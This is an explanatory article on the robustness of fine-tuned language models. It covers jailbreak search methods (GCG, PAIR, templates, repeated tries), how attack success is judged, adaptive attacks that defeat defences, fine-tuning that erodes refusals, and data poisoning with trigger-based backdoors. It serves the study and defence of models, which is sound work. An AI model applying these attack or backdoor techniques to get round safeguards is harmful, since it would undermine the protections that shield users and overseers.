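# Test-time and training-time robustness of fine-tuned language models

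## How a language model is fine-tuned and where it can be attacked

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. A company that wants one for its own purposes usually takes a model that another organisation has trained on an enormous body of text and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a small set of the company's own examples. A fine-tuned model is robust to the extent that it keeps behaving as intended when someone tries to make it misbehave. An attacker can target either the finished model or its training.

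*Test-time robustness* is how well a model with fixed weights keeps behaving as intended when an attacker chooses the input. *Training-time robustness* is how well a model behaves as intended after training that an attacker partly or fully controls. It is called *poisoning robustness* when the attacker supplies only some of the training data and someone else trains the model, and *tamper resistance* when the attacker does the fine-tuning and tries to remove the model's safeguards.

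A company that sells household appliances might want a support assistant. It could fine-tune an existing chat model on 5,000 examples, each pairing a customer's question with the answer a good support agent would give.

### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) introduced a model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token.

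The loss measures how badly the model predicted. For language models it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next:

loss = −ln(p)

If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. If it gave 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Training is a search for weights that make the average loss over the training examples small. The gradient contains, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. A gradient step then moves all the trainable weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

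new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, splits each training step into two commands, one that computes the gradients and one that updates the weights (Thinking Machines Lab, *One Year of Tinker*, 2026). If the appliance company feeds in its examples 50 at a time, one pass through all 5,000 takes 100 steps.

Fine-tuning computes weight updates the same way whoever wrote an example, so an attacker's record changes the weights just as a support agent's does. More generally, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) point out in *The security of machine learning* that many learning methods assume the training data and the data the system receives later come from the same distribution. That assumption justifies minimising the loss on the training set. An attacker can break it by changing either the data the model learns from or the data it receives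 afterwards.

### From raw text to a support assistant

The developer first pretrains the model to predict the next token in text gathered from across the internet. This is far more text than anyone could read. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) cite an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but is not yet much of an assistant, and which has picked up unwanted tendencies along with useful ones.

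In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model with the same kind of loss, but on a much smaller set of demonstrations, each a prompt paired with an ideal answer. The appliance company's 5,000 examples are such demonstrations.

In preference tuning, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a separate reward model to predict those marks, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Google offers DPO to customers for some of its Gemini models. Its announcement, *Preference tuning now available for Gemini 2.5 Flash models on Vertex AI*, recommends supervised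 fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, then applying DPO to the resulting model.

Refusal training applies these methods to prompts that include harmful requests, with a refusal as the demonstrated or preferred answer. Gradient steps then make the model more likely to refuse requests that resemble the harmful ones in training. Adversarial training goes further and trains on attacks generated against the model. Refusal training does not necessarily erase the answers the model would otherwise have given, and Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers may try to recover the harmful capabilities it curbs.

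In an October 2026 experiment reported in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and now old open model, in plain wording and without any tricks. With one response per request, their automatic judge flagged no harmful answers. With 100 responses per request, at an ordinary setting that lets answers vary, it flagged at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. Some responses were incoherent or irrelevant, so half may be too high. Still, the result is consistent with refusal training having made harmful answers improbable without ruling them out.

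The appliance company does not have to adjust every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Where the model has a square table of weights W, with d rows and d columns, LoRA adds the product of two thin tables, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns:

W(new) = W + B × A

The number r is the rank. With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the company trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million, or 0.4% as many. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* says that LoRA is cheaper and needs less data, while full fine-tuning has higher potential quality. The company can store the trained addition, or adapter, in a separate file. If it notices an attack, it can then remove the adapter to restore the original model.

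Who can fine-tune a model depends on how its developer releases it. Through a provider's interface, a customer typically uploads examples, the provider trains the model on its own machines, and the customer can query the result but never receives the weights. The provider can inspect the data before training and the model afterwards. OpenAI is ending this service. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned lost access on 7 May 2026, those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July, and the remaining customers can start no new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* gives a limit of 10 million text examples, two thousand times what the appliance company has.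 Tinker gives customers more control, since they write their own training loop and loss while Thinking Machines Lab runs the hardware. It offers models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can then fine-tune the model in private, and the developer has no practical way to recall the copies. Vassilev and colleagues group fine-tuning interfaces and open weights under "model control" because both let an outsider change the parameters. The two are very different for a defender, because a provider can intervene only when the fine-tuning goes through its interface.

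### Scoring an answer for harmfulness

Researchers testing an attack must decide which answers count as harmful, but there are usually too many to read. They often search each answer for stock refusal phrases instead, and count the attack as successful if they find none. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can be misleading. An earlier study had reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, GPT-4 did not refuse, but its answers were mostly too vacuous or incoherent to be useful.

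Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, consists of 313 forbidden requests in six categories and an automatic judge. The judge is a second language model that receives the request, the answer and a set of scoring instructions. It decides whether the answer is a refusal (1 if so, 0 if not) and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

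score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0 regardless of its ratings. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 1) / 2, or 0.875. An empty answer that doesn't refuse but gets the lowest rating for both also scores 0, whereas a search for refusal phrases would count it as a successful attack.

Souly and colleagues checked the StrongREJECT judge against five paid labellers, who rated 1,361 answers from four models under 17 jailbreaks (inputs meant to make a model comply with a request it should refuse). On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge scored answers 0.012 higher than the labellers on average, while the phrase search scored them 0.484 higher. The phrase search also tended to reverse the labellers' ranking of the jailbreaks, with a rank correlation of −0.39, compared with 0.85 for the judge. HarmBench, a rival classifier from the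 same period, came close to StrongREJECT on both measures, so the results are much stronger evidence against phrase matching than for this particular judge.

The choice of judge can decide the result of a study. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks against three models and counted an answer as harmful if it scored above 0.5 under StrongREJECT's criteria. Translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases according to phrase matching, but in only 4 according to the judge. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 final answers they reviewed just translated the request back into English. But judges cannot simply be ranked from lenient to strict. An attack that wraps the request in a science-fiction story scored 37% under the StrongREJECT criteria and 0% under a different trained classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also used a different judge model from Souly and colleagues,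 so the agreement with human labellers may not carry over.

A convincing answer may also be wrong, so a StrongREJECT score measures how useful an answer appears more than how much damage it does. The score also doesn't suit every attack. If an attacker wants the appliance company's assistant to send customers to a fraudulent repair site, a successful answer will look polite, and simply checking whether it contains the link would be a better test.

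### What a threat model contains

Whether an attack is alarming depends on what the attacker needed to carry it out. Security researchers describe this in a threat model, which Barreno and colleagues define as a profile of attackers covering their motivation and capabilities. In machine learning, a threat model consists of the attacker's goal, knowledge and powers.

The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists four goals for attackers of generative models: making the system unavailable to others, making it produce wrong or manipulated output, extracting private information, and getting around restrictions on its use. An attacker's knowledge ranges from black-box, where the attacker can do little more than send queries, to white-box, where the attacker knows everything, including the weights. White-box attackers are less common in practice than in research, but researchers study them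 to learn how a system performs in the worst case. Barreno and colleagues likewise prefer overestimating an attacker to underestimating one. For generative models, the taxonomy lists four attacker capabilities: sending queries, altering documents that the model will read while it works, inserting or changing training data, and changing the model's parameters. A useful threat model also limits the number of attempts, records, or fine-tuning steps available to the attacker, which is called the attack budget.

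Barreno and colleagues distinguished attacks on training from attacks on the finished system in 2006, and developed the distinction in *The security of machine learning*, with spam filters as their main example. *Causative* attacks influence learning through control over training data, while *exploratory* attacks leave the training alone and exploit mistakes that the finished system already makes. A spammer who disguises the words in a message to get it past the filter is mounting an exploratory attack. For a causative attack, suppose the spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" and knows that the filter retrains on recent mail. The spammer first sends harmless messages that contain the same words, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words learns to treat those words as harmless, and then lets the spam through.

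Barreno and colleagues also sorted attacks by two further criteria: whether they let harmful inputs through or block legitimate ones, and whether they aim at one case or many. This makes eight classes, but the split between causative and exploratory attacks is the one that has lasted. The current NIST taxonomy calls them *poisoning*, which happens during training, and *evasion*, which happens at deployment. Evasion originally meant altering an input, often imperceptibly, so that a classifier gets it wrong. A hostile prompt to a chatbot need not resemble any innocent original. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues instead use the terms direct prompting attacks, when the user is the attacker, and indirect prompt injection, when the attack is in a document that the model reads.

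Researchers also use "poisoning" in different senses. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that some use it only when the attacker supplies data and the victim trains the model, while others also include cases where the attacker trains the model and hands it over. Fendley and colleagues call the first case data poisoning and the second model poisoning. Poisoning robustness, as defined above, concerns only data poisoning.

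### Four people around the support assistant

| Person | Goal | Powers | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile user | Make the finished assistant do something it should refuse | Writes prompts | Test-time robustness |
| Outsider | Make the assistant learn something the company did not intend | Slips records into the 5,000 examples | Poisoning robustness |
| Hostile customer of the model's developer | Remove the refusals and use the model for harm | Chooses all the data and fine-tunes | Tamper resistance |
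| Careless curator | Build a good assistant | Selects the 5,000 examples | None, as there is no attacker |

The outsider's budget can be measured as a count or a rate. Fifty bad records among the 5,000 are a poison count of 50 and a poisoning rate of 1%. If the company adds more clean data, the count stays at 50 but the rate falls. The outsider may want the bad behaviour to show all the time or only when a chosen trigger appears in the input, and an attack that uses a trigger is called a backdoor.

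The hostile user and the outsider can be the same person. If the company saves its support chats and retrains on them, a hostile user's prompts become training data. Something like this happened to Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016 and that updated itself from its conversations. Users poisoned it in less than 24 hours, Vassilev and colleagues recount, and Microsoft took it down.

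The hostile customer, who has the same access to the developer's chat model as the appliance company, fits the older theory least well. Barreno and colleagues considered an attacker with arbitrary control over all of the training data and found it hard to see how a system could learn anything useful. Their defender wants training to succeed, but here the developer wants it to fail in at least one respect, because the refusals from earlier training should survive whatever the customer does next.

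The curator means no harm and falls outside any threat model, but might fill the 5,000 examples with chats in which agents agreed to everything customers asked. If the finished assistant then refuses less often than the original model did, the company cannot tell from the drop alone whether the outsider or the curator caused it. An experiment on poisoning therefore needs a comparison model, fine-tuned in the same way on data that nobody has tampered with.

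## Test-time robustness and how it is measured

Once the appliance company has finished fine-tuning its assistant, a hostile user can change only the text it receives. Most customers will never type anything that makes the assistant misbehave, but a hostile user searches for text that does. Test-time robustness therefore depends on the worst input that user can find, which may be nothing like a typical one.

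### The worst permitted input

Take an input x and the output y that the company intends for it. The permitted set P(x) contains every input that the attacker may use in place of x. For a model with fixed weights θ,

robust loss(θ) = average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in P(x) of loss(θ, x′, y) ]

A lower number means a more robust model. If P(x) contains only x, the formula gives the ordinary test loss. If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, it gives the share of inputs for which at least one permitted change makes the model fail.

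*Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, which adds together the loss on the altered input, the loss on the original, and a penalty for the gap between the model's results on the two. It also covers accidental changes, such as spelling mistakes and unfamiliar subject matter. The narrower definition is enough when there is an attacker.

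A robustness figure means little without its permitted set. In text classification, researchers often let the attacker swap a few words for near-synonyms. A 20-word sentence with ten candidate replacements for each word has about 1.2 million versions with at most three swaps, few enough for a computer to check all of them. Against chat models, researchers often let the attacker add a string of k tokens to a harmful request. With k = 20 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings. If the attacker may write any prompt, x specifies only the attacker's goal, and only the model's maximum input length limits the permitted set.

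A model that is robust to a small set of attacks may not be robust to a larger set. *SlotGCG* (2026) found that models that had seemed robust to strings added at the end of a request were less robust when the attacker could insert tokens elsewhere in it.

### Searching for bad inputs and training on them

Attackers can't try every string, so they search for ones that work. Gradient-guided search, which requires access to the weights, uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead of the weights to find token replacements that are likely to push the model towards complying. The best-known example, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adjusts a string added to the prompt, and the result usually looks like gibberish. An attacker who can only send queries can have another language model rewrite the prompt after each refusal, as in Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). People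 also write jailbreaks by hand, often as templates that fit any request.

Readable attacks seem to transfer better to other models. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that prompts PAIR found against Vicuna, an older open chat model, worked on other models more often than GCG's strings did, except on GPT-3.5. The suggested reason is that PAIR's prompts work through their meaning, which other models also respond to.

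Adversarial training puts the same search inside the training loop. The developer looks for weights that make the robust loss small:

min over θ of { average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in P(x) of loss(θ, x′, y) ] }

In practice, the developer alternates between attacking the model and training it. An attack finds a bad input for the current weights, a gradient step makes the intended output more likely on that input, and the attack starts again on the new weights. This takes a lot of compute because each round of training includes a search. It also uses whatever the attack finds in place of the true maximum. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which adversarial training helped against the attack used in training but less against unfamiliar ones.

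Adversarial training can bring uneven gains even against a familiar attack. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025) trained BERT, an older text-classification model, to detect hate speech, then political bias, then gender bias. In one version, 10% of the training data was adversarial. After all three stages, a word-swapping attack succeeded against 26.4% of the correctly classified gender-bias examples, down from 33.1% without adversarial training. For political bias the rate fell only from 29.7% to 28.2%, and for hate speech, the first task, it rose from 21.6% to 25.3%.

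### Robust accuracy, attack success and judge scores

For a classifier, robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the model still gets right after the attack. Attack success rate usually has a different denominator, the examples that the model got right beforehand. The two are linked:

robust accuracy = ordinary accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can therefore give seemingly contradictory results. Turbal and colleagues gave GPT-2 medium, a small 2019 model, extra training on related data before fine-tuning it to detect gender bias. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 74.3% to 80.6% and its attack success rate from 45.2% to 49.1%. Robust accuracy barely changed, from 40.8% to 41.0%, because the extra correct answers offset the extra successful attacks. The extra training therefore looks harmless if the concern is the total number of errors under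 attack, but harmful if the concern is how easily an attacker can overturn a correct answer.

For a chat model, attack success rate is normally the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains an answer that a judge counts as harmful. The rate depends on how answers are judged. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that GCG looked far more successful when only an answer's opening words were checked than when a model judged the answers. Some studies report the judge's average score instead. The distribution of scores is also useful, because an average of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 could mean that 30% of the answers were fully useful to the attacker or that all of them were slightly useful.

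### Repeated tries

A hostile user can usually try again. If each try at a request succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, an attacker has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 300. A model that withstands 99% of attempts therefore gives little protection against an attacker who can automate them.

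Putting a benchmark's average success rate into this formula gives the wrong result when success rates differ between requests. Suppose half the requests succeed on 10% of tries and the other half on 0.1%. After 100 tries, nearly all of the easy half and about a tenth of the hard half will have been broken, or 55% of all requests. Using the average rate of 5.05% would instead give more than 99%.

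*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) reported that attack success over a whole benchmark rises with the number of attempts N, roughly following the power law −log(success rate) = a × N⁻ᵇ, with a and b fitted to the data. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains how this can happen even though the chance of failing on any single request falls exponentially, which is much faster. Very hard requests slow the average improvement, and if there are enough of them in the right proportions, the average follows a power law. Too few requests were this hard for Llama 3 8B, and its success curve did not follow a power law.

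*Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the curve is a clean power law. It attributes the faster growth that others had seen at large N to the limited size of the benchmarks. This makes sense, since a finite benchmark has a hardest request, and once attacks start to succeed on it, no harder requests remain to slow the curve. Forecasts of the results of 10,000 attempts from the first hundred depend on which account is right.

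### Why a failed search proves little

The robust loss includes a maximum over inputs, and an attack tries only some of those inputs, so its success rate is a lower bound on the worst case. If an attack succeeds on 14% of requests, the worst-case rate is at least 14%, provided the judge is right about those answers. An attack that never succeeds leaves the lower bound at zero.

If 100 independent attempts to get a model to comply with a request all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3%. But at 3%, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The bound also applies only to the tester's method of generating attempts, and an attacker can use a different one.

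Evaluations that fail to find a successful attack have often greatly overestimated robustness. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues that got past 12 recent defences with success rates above 90%, although the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind. A static test instead takes prompts that worked on an undefended model and replays them against the defended one. Some evaluators also tamper with the model's weights to try to expose failures that their prompts missed.

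### A certificate for a few edited words

A certificate bounds the risk from above, because it covers every input in the permitted set, including those that nobody has tried. Huang and colleagues built one for text classifiers whose attacker may insert, delete or substitute up to r words. Suppose the appliance company wants to filter spam from its support inbox. The method, a form of randomised smoothing, works as follows:

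1. The company chooses a deletion rate, say 90%, and fine-tunes a classifier on emails from which a program has deleted words at random at that rate.
2. When an email arrives, the program makes 1,000 copies, deletes each word of each copy with probability 90%, and classifies what is left. The label with the most votes is the prediction.
3. The program classifies 4,000 such copies to estimate the vote shares. It computes a cautious low estimate for the winning label, μ₁, and a cautious high estimate for the runner-up, μ₂, which hold together with 95% confidence.
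4. With p as the deletion rate, the certified number of edits is r = log base p of (2 + μ₂ − μ₁)/2, rounded down.

The formula is easiest to understand for substitutions. If an attacker replaces r words, the random deletion removes all of them with probability pʳ, which leaves the classifier with the same input it would have had without the attack. The attack can therefore change at most a share 1 − pʳ of the votes, and the prediction is safe as long as μ₁ minus that share is at least μ₂ plus that share. Insertions and deletions need a longer argument because they change the length of the text, but the same radius applies to them.

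With μ₁ = 0.98 and μ₂ = 0.02, the formula gives 6.2, so the certificate covers six replaced words. Together they can shift at most 47% of the votes (1 − 0.9⁶), which leaves the winner with at least 51% and the runner-up with at most 49%, but a seventh replacement could reverse the result.

Huang and colleagues certified a median of six edits on a spam data set whose emails averaged 228 words, and accuracy fell only from 98.0% to 97.8%. Six is also the most the method can certify at a 90% deletion rate, since even a unanimous vote yields 6.6 before rounding down. A higher rate allows more edits but leaves the classifier less text. On satirical news, with 95% deletion, the median was eight edits and accuracy fell from 94.2% to 92.1%. Results were worse on film reviews, with a median of two edits and a drop in accuracy from 93.5% to 88.3%, perhaps because a single "not" can change a review's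 meaning.

Longer texts can usually lose more words and still make sense, so *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) varies the deletion rate with the length of the text. In the best case, this increased the median number of texts covered by the certificate by a factor of 10³⁰. The gain is less dramatic than it sounds, because each additional permitted edit greatly multiplies the number of possible texts. Randomised smoothing also requires considerable computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), which looks for certificates that need less, uses a baseline of 2,000 model runs per input.

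None of this helps much with jailbreaks. Adding a 20-token string takes far more than six edits, and a prompt written from scratch has no meaningful distance from a harmless original. The vote also needs a short list of labels, whereas a support assistant can answer the same question in countless ways. For chat models, the evidence on test-time robustness comes almost entirely from searches, which give only lower bounds.

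### Success against computation

One way to make those lower bounds more informative is to report what the search cost. A step of GCG, which tests many candidate strings, takes far more arithmetic than filling in a template, yet both may count as one attempt. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measured attacks in floating-point operations, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer. One run of a model takes roughly

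2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

operations, and computing gradients takes about twice as many again. The total for an attack includes the runs of the target, the judge and, for PAIR, the attacking model. A risk-compute curve then plots the share of requests on which the attack has succeeded against the average computation spent per request.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested three attacks (GCG, PAIR and the hand-written templates of JailBroken) on ten models from the Tulu 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families. Each attack had up to ten steps per request. They used the 200 harmful requests of HarmBench and another 100 from a second benchmark, repeated every run with ten random seeds, and had Llama-3.1-8B judge the answers. The table gives the HarmBench success rate after ten steps for eight of the models. The numbers in brackets are the computation needed to reach 50% success, in trillions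 of operations. The Tulu 3 rows show successive stages of training. RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, rewards answers that a program can check.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 100% (59.3) | 100% (11.2) | 100% (9.2) |
| after supervised fine-tuning | 31% (never) | 42% (never) | 50% (52.4) |
| after DPO | 52% (521) | 75% (79.9) | 67% (40.9) |
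| after RLVR | 54% (504) | 79% (72.4) | 90% (25.7) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% (20.0) | 99% (15.5) | 99% (8.2) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% (400) | 97% (38.9) | 94% (22.8) |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% (never) | 98% (31.3) | 86% (21.2) |
| Qwen3 4B-SafeRL | 67% (189) | 75% (44.8) | 83% (24.5) |

Tulu 3 was hardest to attack after supervised fine-tuning, and later training stages removed part of that protection. The developers presumably had other reasons for those stages, but customers can't assume that the last version of a model is the safest.

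SafeRL is a version of Qwen3 4B trained with reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in natural language. It resisted PAIR better than the ordinary version did, but GCG succeeded against it almost twice as often. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that SafeRL's training did not cover strings like GCG's, which is a familiar weakness of adversarial training. SafeRL's protection also varied by category of harm. The template attack needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% success on harassment and bullying, the most resistant category, as on cybercrime, the least resistant.

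The computation figures are probably safest to use for comparing models of the same size under the same attack. Reaching 50% with GCG took 20 times as much arithmetic on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion one, but the larger model also takes 14 times as much arithmetic to run. Much of the increase therefore comes from running a larger model, whether or not it resists the attack better. The absolute numbers are also hard to reconcile with the stated method. Under the formula and text lengths that Ehghaghi and colleagues give, a single template step against an 8-billion-parameter model should take over 30 trillion operations, most of them for the judge, but they report 9.2 trillion for reaching 50% on the Tulu 3 base model.

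An attacker without access to the target's weights can run GCG on a small open model and send the resulting strings to the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues simulated this with Qwen3 8B as the target. The strings worked on 15% of requests, and further optimisation added little. It is unclear how much compute the attack needed, because they give the source of the strings as an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model when describing the set-up, but as the much smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B when reporting the results.

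The curves are still lower bounds, because none of the three attacks adapts to a particular defence and GCG runs for only ten steps, whereas researchers commonly run it for hundreds. "Never" in the table means "not within ten steps".

### Fine-tuning with no attacker in training

The appliance company might start from a model that has done well in such tests. The assistant may not inherit that robustness, even if all 5,000 examples are clean.

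Turbal and colleagues tested ten models with 110 million to 2.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 600 examples of a target task, either directly or after a first round of training on 12,000 examples of a related task, and then ran two word-swapping attacks. Averaged over the two attacks, the success rate was higher with the extra round in 25 of 30 combinations of model and task. For GPT-2 on gender bias, it rose from 39.7% to 47.8% while ordinary accuracy improved from 76.3% to 79.1%, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed this loss of robustness. The study compared two ways of fine-tuning and did not compare fine-tuned models with untouched ones. Its models were also classifiers, so it could not measure refusals.

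In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) ran optimised attacks on a chat model, Llama-3.1-8B, before and after LoRA fine-tuning. The GCG attack succeeded on 13.8% of harmful requests against the original model, 16.3% after fine-tuning on general instructions, and 18.8% after fine-tuning on legal or cybersecurity texts. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test set of 80 requests, in which case the largest of these increases would be four more successes. Fine-tuning on openly harmful data raised the rate to 35% or more, so the test could detect a large effect, but it found at most a small one for ordinary data.

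Most other studies send the fine-tuned model undisguised harmful requests. This is the weakest possible test, since the permitted set has only one member, yet some models fail it badly. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a widely used instruction data set. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, compared with 2.4% when they used LoRA instead.

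Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, also used LoRA on the same model, with 100 ordinary examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. The average score for answers to harmful requests went from 1.01 to 1.00, on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful help). Both studies found no damage when they used LoRA on about a hundred examples, and the apparent contradiction between them comes from differences in how they trained.

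The appliance company has 5,000 examples, however, and LoRA's protection weakens with that many. Guo and colleagues used 5,000 Alpaca examples and found unsafe answers to 44.8% of requests under LoRA and 71.2% under full fine-tuning. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used LoRA with about 14,600 harmless examples, and harmful compliance rose in every combination of two models and two data sets. It rose much less when they trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions. This suggests that the increase comes more from the new content or style of the answers than from training itself.

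The lost refusals seem to be recoverable. After the 100-example runs, Guo and colleagues used ten safety examples to bring unsafe answers back to zero. In one version of the model, starting each answer with an apology cut the rate of unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1%.

It is less clear how much of this would happen to a company with a real task. Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning on 100 examples also cut the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%, and a company would probably notice such damage and change its settings. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers should choose settings as practitioners do, by accuracy on the task. When they did so with LoRA, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers slightly more often after training on school mathematics (6.9%, up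 from 5.1%) and slightly less often after training on science questions (3.6%). For the model trained on mathematics, whether harmful answers became more or less common depended on which set of harmful requests they used.

After training on multiple-choice questions, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answered everything with a single letter, and the judge marked many of those letters as unsafe. The study's most alarming figure, a rise in harmful answers from 27.0% to 48.7% of requests, was therefore largely a measurement error.

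Published fine-tunes are not consistently safer or less safe than their general-purpose counterparts either. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models violated safety rules less often than their counterparts, and the average difference was not statistically significant.

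The company therefore has to test its own assistant before and after fine-tuning, using the same attacks, budget and judge. A single run may not be enough, since Fraser and colleagues got harmful compliance rates from 73% to 82% for one small Llama model by changing only the random seed.

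## Robustness to poisoned fine-tuning data and how it is measured

An outsider who can slip records into the appliance company's 5,000 fine-tuning examples looks for a training set that makes the model misbehave. Each candidate set produces a different model, whereas a hostile user looking for a bad input faces a single fixed model.

### The worst permitted training set

Let A be the training procedure, which turns a starting model θ₀ and a dataset D into a fine-tuned model A(θ₀, D). Let B(D, k) contain every dataset that the attacker can make from D by inserting or altering at most k records. Then

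worst-case harm(k) = max over D′ in B(D, k) of harm(A(θ₀, D′))

Harm is whatever score the attacker wants to raise, such as the share of answers that link to a fraudulent repair site. Lower harm means better robustness to poisoning. Careful testers average harm over several random seeds.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, use the same kind of definition, with k as the number of records by which two datasets differ. They count replacing a record as two changes, removing the old record and inserting the new one.

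If A simply minimises the average loss, the definition becomes

max over D′ in B(D, k) of harm(θ*), where θ* = the weights that minimise the average loss on D′

The attacker's maximisation now contains the company's minimisation, the reverse of the nesting in adversarial training. Searching for the worst case therefore takes a lot of compute, because each poisoned dataset needs a whole fine-tuning run to check, whereas a hostile prompt needs only one run of the model. Researchers usually create poisoned data using a single recipe, train on it and report what happens. The result is a lower bound on the worst case, as it is for jailbreaks, but probably a looser one, because the tester has tried a handful of datasets instead of thousands of prompts.

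Poisoning robustness is defined in terms of D, A and θ₀, and changing any of them can change the result. A developer can measure the test-time robustness of a finished model once and publish the figure, but cannot do this for poisoning robustness, because the fine-tuned model does not exist until a customer has chosen the data and the settings.

### Degradation, general shifts and backdoors

Some poisoned data makes the model worse in general. An attacker might add wrong answers about fuses and filters, for example, until the model is useless, without caring which mistakes it makes.

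Other poisoned data shifts the model's behaviour in a chosen direction on every prompt, or on every prompt about a particular subject. Fendley and colleagues describe a study in which 100 to 500 politically slanted answers were enough to give a model a political bias that extended to topics the examples had not covered.

A backdoored model behaves normally until the trigger appears in its input. The first triggers for language models were odd strings, which stand out to anyone reading the data. Later triggers include a writing style or a type of sentence, such as one that opens with a "when" clause. A user who sets off one of these later triggers may not know it exists.

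These types overlap. A backdoor can make a model write gibberish, which is degradation with a trigger, and a trigger as broad as "any question about dishwashers" is close to a general shift. The distinction still matters for testing because the company's ordinary quality checks would probably catch a degraded assistant, and a few questions on the right subject would expose a general shift. A backdoor can pass both checks unless a tester happens to include the trigger.

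### Five measurements

The simplest way to measure the effect of poisoned data is to subtract the model's score before fine-tuning from its score after. This difference can include damage from ordinary fine-tuning, so a better measure subtracts the score of a model fine-tuned on untampered data from the score of the poisoned model.

The main measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate on inputs that contain the trigger. Fendley and colleagues define it as the average of a success function, chosen by the attacker, that rates each output from 0 to 1. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) shows that a function that counts only harmful content can miss a backdoor the model has learned. It studied backdoors trained by pairing prompts that contain a trigger with the one-word answer "Sure". In open Llama models trained on more than about 50 poisoned examples, adding the trigger made harmful answers about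 five times as common. Past the same point, GPT-3.5-turbo answered "Sure" to nearly 100% of triggered prompts but then stopped, so its rate of harmful answers was about zero.

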